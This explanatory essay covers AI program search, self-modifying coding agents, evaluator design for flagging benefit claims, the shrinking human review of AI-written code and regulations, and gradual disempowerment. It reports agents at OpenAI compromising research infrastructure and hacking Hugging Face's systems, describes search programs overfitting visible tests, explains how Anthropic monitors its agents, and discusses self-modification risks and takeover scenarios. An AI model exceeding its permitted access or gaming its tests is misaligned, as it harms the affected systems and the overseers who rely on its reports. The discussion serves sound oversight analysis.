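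A higher score on the visible test doesn't always show that the program is better. The researchers retested the winning programs for programming competition tasks on hidden cases. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning their programs had improved on the visible test but got worse on the hidden one. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its visible score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden cases, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606 on the same problem.

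Newer systems give the language model more to do between evaluations. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), an agent, which is a language model that can use tools and act over many steps, runs its own experiments on a candidate before submitting it to the evaluator. *EvoMaestro* (2026) instead aims to make such systems easier for experts to follow and direct, observing that existing ones mostly run as automated pipelines with few ways to steer a search.

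Program search has become a commercial product. Google opened its AlphaEvolve system to all its cloud customers in July 2026. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's report on the system's first year, says that the system has become a regular tool for designing Google's chips and that it cut errors in one DNA-sequencing method by 30%. These are the company's own figures, and it had good reason to choose flattering examples.

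*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes customers of AlphaEvolve, none of whom describes using it to write rules for making decisions about individuals. The closest example is Klarna, a payments company that lends to shoppers. Klarna used AlphaEvolve to explore nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, but it doesn't say whether that model helps decide who gets credit.

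Researchers have used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict what people do. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) describes a search for a program that models how players choose in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. The search started from a program that treated all three moves as equally likely. The researchers limited each candidate program to ten adjustable numbers but left the rest of its logic to the search. The same method could use repayment records instead of players' moves to write a program that scores credit.

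### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve rewrites other programs, but computer scientists have also long imagined a program that rewrites itself. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. It then repeats these steps:

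1. Choose an agent from an archive, usually one that has scored well and has few descendants.
2. Have it examine the records of its own test results and propose a new feature for itself.
3. Have it add that feature to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the copy on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, where agents fix or extend existing software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. The agents had, for instance, given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

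Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the agent had merely adapted to its tests. The agent from the SWE-bench run had never used the Polyglot benchmark, but it scored 28.9% there, about twice the original agent's score. With a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. These gains suggest that the changes were useful in general. But the best agent from the Polyglot run scored higher on the 50 tasks used in the search (38.0%) than on the full benchmark (30.7%).

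Self-modification seems to have mattered. When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon slowed. They reason that changing an agent's code is a programming task, so an agent that programs better is also better at improving agents. That reasoning would not apply to a benefits system, because getting better at detecting fraud would not make a program better at rewriting itself.

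The agents could not change the language model, which stayed the same throughout, or the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive. People wrote that procedure and picked the benchmarks. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

Later systems have relaxed some of these limits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

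Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something people care about, such as safety, self-modification could make the problem worse with each generation. They ran their agents in isolation from other systems and found no harmful behaviour. The same danger exists in any program search, even one without a sophisticated agent.

### A rule for flagging benefit claims

*EvoMaestro* states that program search works when a solution can be written as a program and a computer can score it automatically with a reliable measure. A rule for flagging suspicious benefit claims is easy to write as a program, but it is harder to find a reliable measure of how well it works.

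Suppose an agency has 10,000 past claims that auditors have checked thoroughly. It overpaid 200 of these people, by $2,000 each. When a rule flags a claim, the agency stops the payments and investigates. The agency wants a better rule, so it uses a program search with this evaluator:

h = money recovered from the flagged claims

Its current rule flags anyone whose tax record shows at least $5,000 more income than they declared. It flags 80 overpaid people and 70 who did nothing wrong, so its score is 80 × $2,000 = $160,000.

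In the first round, the language model proposes three variations. One raises the limit to $8,000, another keeps it at $5,000 but exempts anyone whose payslips explain the difference, and the third lowers it to $2,000. The third wins with $260,000, but the number of people wrongly flagged rises from 70 to 470.

The second round builds on the winner. One candidate adds the payslip check to the $2,000 limit, which spares most innocent people but misses some who were overpaid, so its mark falls to $220,000. Another also flags everyone who had more than one employer during the year. It recovers $340,000 and wins, but it also stops the payments of 2,230 people who did nothing wrong, many of them casual workers with several jobs.

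Nobody at the agency decided to target casual workers, and no person wrote the rule that targets them. The search produced gentler rules but discarded them. The evaluator adds $2,000 to a rule's score for each overpaid person it flags and subtracts nothing for flagging anyone else. Any rule that flags all 200 overpaid people therefore gets the highest possible score, $400,000, even if it flags all 10,000 claims.

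Testing the winning rule on new claims would not reveal the problem, because the rule would recover more money there too. It does exactly what the evaluator measures, so the problem isn't overfitting. If the agency had counted the money it demanded instead of the money people owed, the result would be even worse, because false debts like those of Robodebt would raise the rule's score.

The agency can fix this by including the missing cost. Suppose it values the harm of a wrongful flag at $500:

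h = money recovered − $500 × number of people wrongly flagged

| Rule | Overpaid people flagged | People wrongly flagged | Mark for money alone | Mark with the cost included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule: gap of $5,000 | 80 | 70 | $160,000 | $125,000 |
| Gap of $8,000 | 40 | 20 | $80,000 | $70,000 |
| Gap of $5,000, unless payslips explain it | 70 | 20 | $140,000 | $130,000 |
| Gap of $2,000 | 130 | 470 | $260,000 | $25,000 |
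| Gap of $2,000, unless payslips explain it | 110 | 100 | $220,000 | $170,000 |
| Gap of $2,000, or more than one employer | 170 | 2,230 | $340,000 | −$775,000 |

The $5,000 rule with the payslip check now wins the first round. In the second, the search lowers the limit to $2,000 but keeps the check, and the mark rises to $170,000. The language model and the claims are unchanged. The agency still recovers $60,000 more than it did with its old rule, but it wrongly flags 100 people instead of 2,230.

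The size of the cost matters as much as the decision to include one, just as it does when people set a threshold by hand. If each wrongful flag cost $2,000 instead of $500, the $2,000 rule with the payslip check would score only $20,000, while the $5,000 version, which wrongly flags 20 people, would score $100,000.

Coolblue, an online retailer, included a penalty of this kind when it used AlphaEvolve to forecast demand. According to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, its evaluator strictly penalized predicting too few sales, because the company wanted to have enough stock. A retailer loses sales when it runs out of stock, so it has good reason to include that penalty. A benefits agency has less reason to penalize wrongly stopping someone's payments, because the person who then can't pay rent suffers the harm, not the agency.

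## What people still decide when machines write the code

In the benefits example, no employee wrote the rule that the search selected, but the agency still steered the search by deciding how heavily to penalize wrongful flags. People can therefore still control how an algorithm affects others when software writes it.

Writing the code is only part of what people do with software that makes decisions. They may also understand it, check it, set its goal and decide whether to use it. The agency could give up any of these and keep the others:

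| What people give up | What it would mean at the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Writing the code | A language model produces the rule for flagging claims |
| Understanding it | No employee can explain why the rule flags casual workers |
| Checking it | Nobody reads the rule or tries it on past claims before it takes effect |
| Setting its goal | Software decides how bad a wrongful flag is |
| Deciding whether to use it | New rules take effect automatically, and nobody can withdraw them |

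Robodebt shows that it is not enough for people to write a rule and be able to understand it. People wrote Robodebt's rule, and it was easy to understand, since it divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income.

Most of the evidence comes from software companies, because they have gone furthest in handing programming over to machines. It shows what can happen to an organisation's engineers, but not how far banks and benefits agencies have done the same.

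### Writing and understanding

Anthropic, an American AI company, says its language model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding tool in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the figure counts lines of code attributable to Claude. Anthropic sells Claude to programmers, so it has a commercial reason to publish a high number. It also reports that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

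Outside researchers have found a similar share at a mid-sized software company, which took no part in their analysis. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 code changes proposed by 802 developers there. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-authored. It was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit what its engineers spent on it, so the figure can't be generalised to the average firm. But in at least some companies, people have mostly stopped writing code by hand.

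Whether people still understand the code is harder to measure. According to Anthropic, many of its staff thought Claude's code was harder to understand and build on than human code in late 2025, and about as good as human code by mid-2026, though they did not all agree. But people have to read the code for its readability to help them. One employee had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

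Machine-written code can be readable, as AlphaEvolve's one-line formula for Google's data centres shows. If a bank's software wrote a points table, the bank could still read it and find, for example, a 15-point penalty for a late payment.

### Checking

At most software companies, a programmer proposes a change and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the product. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of completed changes within a year. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

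It kept up mainly by giving the reviewing to software as well. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 310 |
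| With a human reviewer's written comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes went through without any human review.

This did not seem to harm the company. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed about the same, and programmers did not have to fix AI-authored changes unusually often. Reviewers also left slightly more comments on AI-authored changes than on similar ones by people. But He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain.

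This gap matters more for decisions about people. If an online shop's payment page breaks, customers complain within minutes and an engineer reverses the change. If a change makes the bank's software count payments as late a day too early, the program keeps running and some applicants get a refusal that looks like any other, so the bank would see no reason to reverse the change.

Automated reviewers catch mistakes that people miss. Anthropic had Claude review earlier changes to its code and found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Engineers had let all of those bugs through. Claude would have missed the other two-thirds, so the experiment supports adding an automated reviewer more than removing the human one.

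Anthropic also uses software to watch its AI agents, about 30,000 of which were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that one monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review. About 50 of those records, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Software therefore chooses which cases employees see, however carefully they may examine each one.

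### When a model also writes the tests

Suppose an agency asks a language model for a program that calculates claimants' fortnightly income from tax records, and for tests of that program. The model writes a program that divides annual income by 26, as if people earned the same amount all year. It then writes a test in which the correct fortnightly income for a person who earned A$26,000 in a year is A$1,000, and the program passes.

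The test relies on the same assumption as the program, so it doesn't reveal the error. The program would have failed immediately if tested on a payslip from a real claimant who earned nothing in the fortnight after losing her job. Human programmers make the same mistake when they test their own work, which is one reason companies ask a colleague to review it.

Adding more AI reviewers may help less than it appears to. If each of three reviewers misses 20% of faults, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only

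0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

If they all miss the same faults, the figure stays at 20%. AI reviewers of scientific papers seem to repeat one another's criticisms more than human reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. AI reviewers repeated each other's criticisms 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. The overlap between an AI and a human was 5.1%, so replacing one member of a human panel with an AI would barely reduce the panel's variety. A panel of three AIs made only about half of the specific criticisms that human panels made.

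Nearly 82% of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that when a large AI conference tried automated reviews, 54% of survey respondents found them useful, but 49% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Both studies are about reviewing papers, not code, but their results favour using human and AI reviewers together over using either alone.

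Companies also use AI to measure how well their AI performs. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, and another copy of Claude judged what counted as success. That judge may be accurate, but if it misses the same mistakes as the copy that did the work, the reported success rate will be too high and nothing in the data will show it.

An evaluator also contains a goal, as the benefits search showed. If the agency tells a model to "write a test for a good fraud rule", the model sets the cost of a wrongful flag, which could be $500, $2,000 or nothing. Employees would then have delegated the most important choice in the system while thinking it was a technical chore.

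### Setting the goal

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. On the company's scale, "leads" means that the AI does most of the task while a person writes a general prompt and supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. None was at the top level, where AI would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution without human involvement.

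The word "leads" therefore suggests more than the index measures, because somebody still wrote the prompt. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, describes a similar division of labour in *Research acceleration* (2026). It says that people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its coding agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention.

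Both accounts come from the companies themselves, which want to appear advanced but under control. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in an independent test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on a language model, and further computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

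The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents proposed sensible ideas but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

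The test covered two papers, and the graders knew AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the papers with a different model had similar results. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

Agents do far better when people have already decided how to measure success. In an experiment that Anthropic describes, two researchers spent about a week trying to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while a team of agents closed 97%. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The contrast with the rejected papers suggests that these systems are still worse at choosing a goal than at reaching one.

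If people set goals only because software does it badly, they may not do so for long. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. In November 2025 the best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 a newer model's did so 64% of the time. Claude was the judge here too, and when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

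In decisions about people, somebody would have to weigh a wrongful stop against a missed fraud even if predictions were perfect. Another reason to keep this task for people is that the public can vote out a minister who does it badly. An institution can do so however capable the software becomes.

People can still lose influence while keeping the final choice. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its researchers worked, so each human decision covered more activity. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the AI testing organisation METR, argues that the reasoning in an Anthropic risk report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. A bank manager who approves a new scoring rule every morning instead of once a year still sets the goals, but has far less time to study each rule's effects.

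### Deciding whether to use it

In July 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to keep training its newest models. It had discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another technology company, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI shut down part of its training system, then restarted it with tighter restrictions. It paused one kind of training for two weeks for the models it intended to release.

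People could therefore still stop the work, even at a company where agents do much of it. But they stopped it after the agents had caused harm, so the decision depended on earlier checking.

Stopping one system can also leave the overall effort almost unchanged. In August, OpenAI restricted a model called Astra because it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for models of that class fell by 59%, but OpenAI reports that about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. An agency that withdrew one fraud rule might likewise move its investigators to the next one.

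The public has to rely mostly on what companies choose to disclose about such decisions. OpenAI says the law should require developers to report how far they have automated their own research. In October 2026, the group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the kind of access to its systems and data that its employees have. If it keeps that promise, they could check figures such as the 26%.

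Over time, it also becomes harder for a bank or an agency to stop using software, even if its officials keep the right to do so. A bank that has just bought a scoring system can switch it off and return the files to its loan officers. Five years later it may have no loan officers, and switching off the system would stop its lending. South Africa's social development department argued similarly in court that grant payments would stop if it had to redesign its checks.

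### Public rules that AI drafts

Governments have also begun to use language models to write rules. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and one employee understood that their job would be to "proofread this machine product". The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft shouldn't take more than 20 minutes and, according to meeting notes, wanted rules that were "good enough".

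According to a staff member, the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule but had not yet published it. A leaked 2025 presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, also proposed that AI write the documents needed to abolish regulations and that lawyers edit them. The US Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and can draft regulatory documents.

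A draft does not bind anyone until people have approved it. The transportation department's drafts would go from its staff to a White House office that reviews regulations. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) explains that American law then generally requires the agency to publish its proposal, take public comments and justify the final rule in detail, and that opponents can ask a court to strike the rule down as arbitrary. On paper, people keep control of the goal, the checking and the decision to adopt the rule.

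How much people really check is hard to find out. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, writes that American agencies now use AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge using it for specific rules. Her abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), adds that readers may be unable to detect AI-generated text. Someone who wanted to challenge a rule because nobody had properly reviewed the draft would not know which one to choose.

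Time is again the likeliest problem. If Zerzan's 20 minutes is right, one employee could produce 24 drafts in an eight-hour day. Suppose each is 300 pages long and takes two minutes a page to read:

24 × 300 × 2 minutes = 14,400 minutes = 240 hours

Reading one day's drafts would take six weeks, not counting the time needed to look up legal citations. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

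*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay on the website of a Harvard law journal, proposes that agencies generate no more text than their staff can properly review. It also advises against using a model where checking the answer would take as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can check whether a draft describes one court case correctly, but would struggle to confirm that a rule is consistent with every relevant precedent.

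The essay applies the same test to public comments. Agencies are developing AI tools to sort the thousands of comments a proposed rule can attract, but they may not be able to tell what a summary has left out unless somebody reads the originals. For many people, a comment is the only chance to affect a regulation before it applies to them. If one model drafts the rule and another summarises the objections, a truck driver's warning about a dangerous requirement might never reach an official.

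Defenders of AI drafting can say that ministers and agency heads have always signed rules that somebody else wrote. The essay accepts the comparison and suggests that agencies could supervise a model much as they supervise junior staff. But former federal officials have warned that judges could overturn actions in which agencies used AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). That risk gives agencies reason to review drafts carefully, but also to keep quiet about how they produced them.

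### Gradual disempowerment

The five-part test looks at one system at a time. Some researchers fear a loss of control that it would miss, because it would come from many institutions adopting AI for sensible reasons. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that even step-by-step progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, the state and other systems on which people depend. In outline, the argument runs:

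1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them, for example as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI could gradually do more of what institutions need people for.
3. Institutions would then have less reason to serve people, and people would have less power to make them.
4. So humanity could lose control of its institutions without any sudden breakthrough or hostile machine.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one way AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent disaster for humanity, by taking over so many jobs that people can no longer afford to live. Governments would then have to manage how society adopts AI and make sure people's needs are met, since making each system safer would not be enough.

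The first premise is only partly true. Retired people do little paid work, but democratic governments treat them with care because they vote. A government that no longer needed its citizens' labour would still need their votes, unless those in power used AI to weaken elections as well. But benefit claimants, whose labour agencies have never needed, were harmed in Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal while human officials ran the system. Those cases suggest that people without bargaining power can suffer even when humans run the institutions, and that more of us might be in that position if our work lost its value.

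The argument also applies differently to different institutions. A bank, for example, needs borrowers even if it needs no loan officers, so it has a reason to treat good customers well. That reason would weaken if its customers lost their jobs to AI and could no longer repay their loans.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a related scenario, questions whether the process would continue smoothly. It observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose power. But chip factories, power stations and research laboratories depend on a functioning society. If millions of people lost their incomes, unrest could interrupt that progress, or voters could force governments to slow it down. Either outcome would involve some hardship, and a government might act only after many people had lost their livelihoods.

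Kulveit and colleagues want more research, regulation and international coordination, as well as ways to strengthen human influence. There is little direct evidence for their long-term prediction, because no state or economy has yet stopped needing human work. But part of the mechanism is already visible on a small scale. The public learned of the transportation department's plan because six of its employees talked to a reporter, some of them alarmed at what they would have to proofread. In Arkansas, Catherine Taylor got her housing assistance because one official looked into a result the software had got wrong. Institutions that need staff have to employ people who may object, help an applicant or call a journalist. An agency that no longer needed staff could follow every formal approval rule and still have nobody inside it who would do any of these things.
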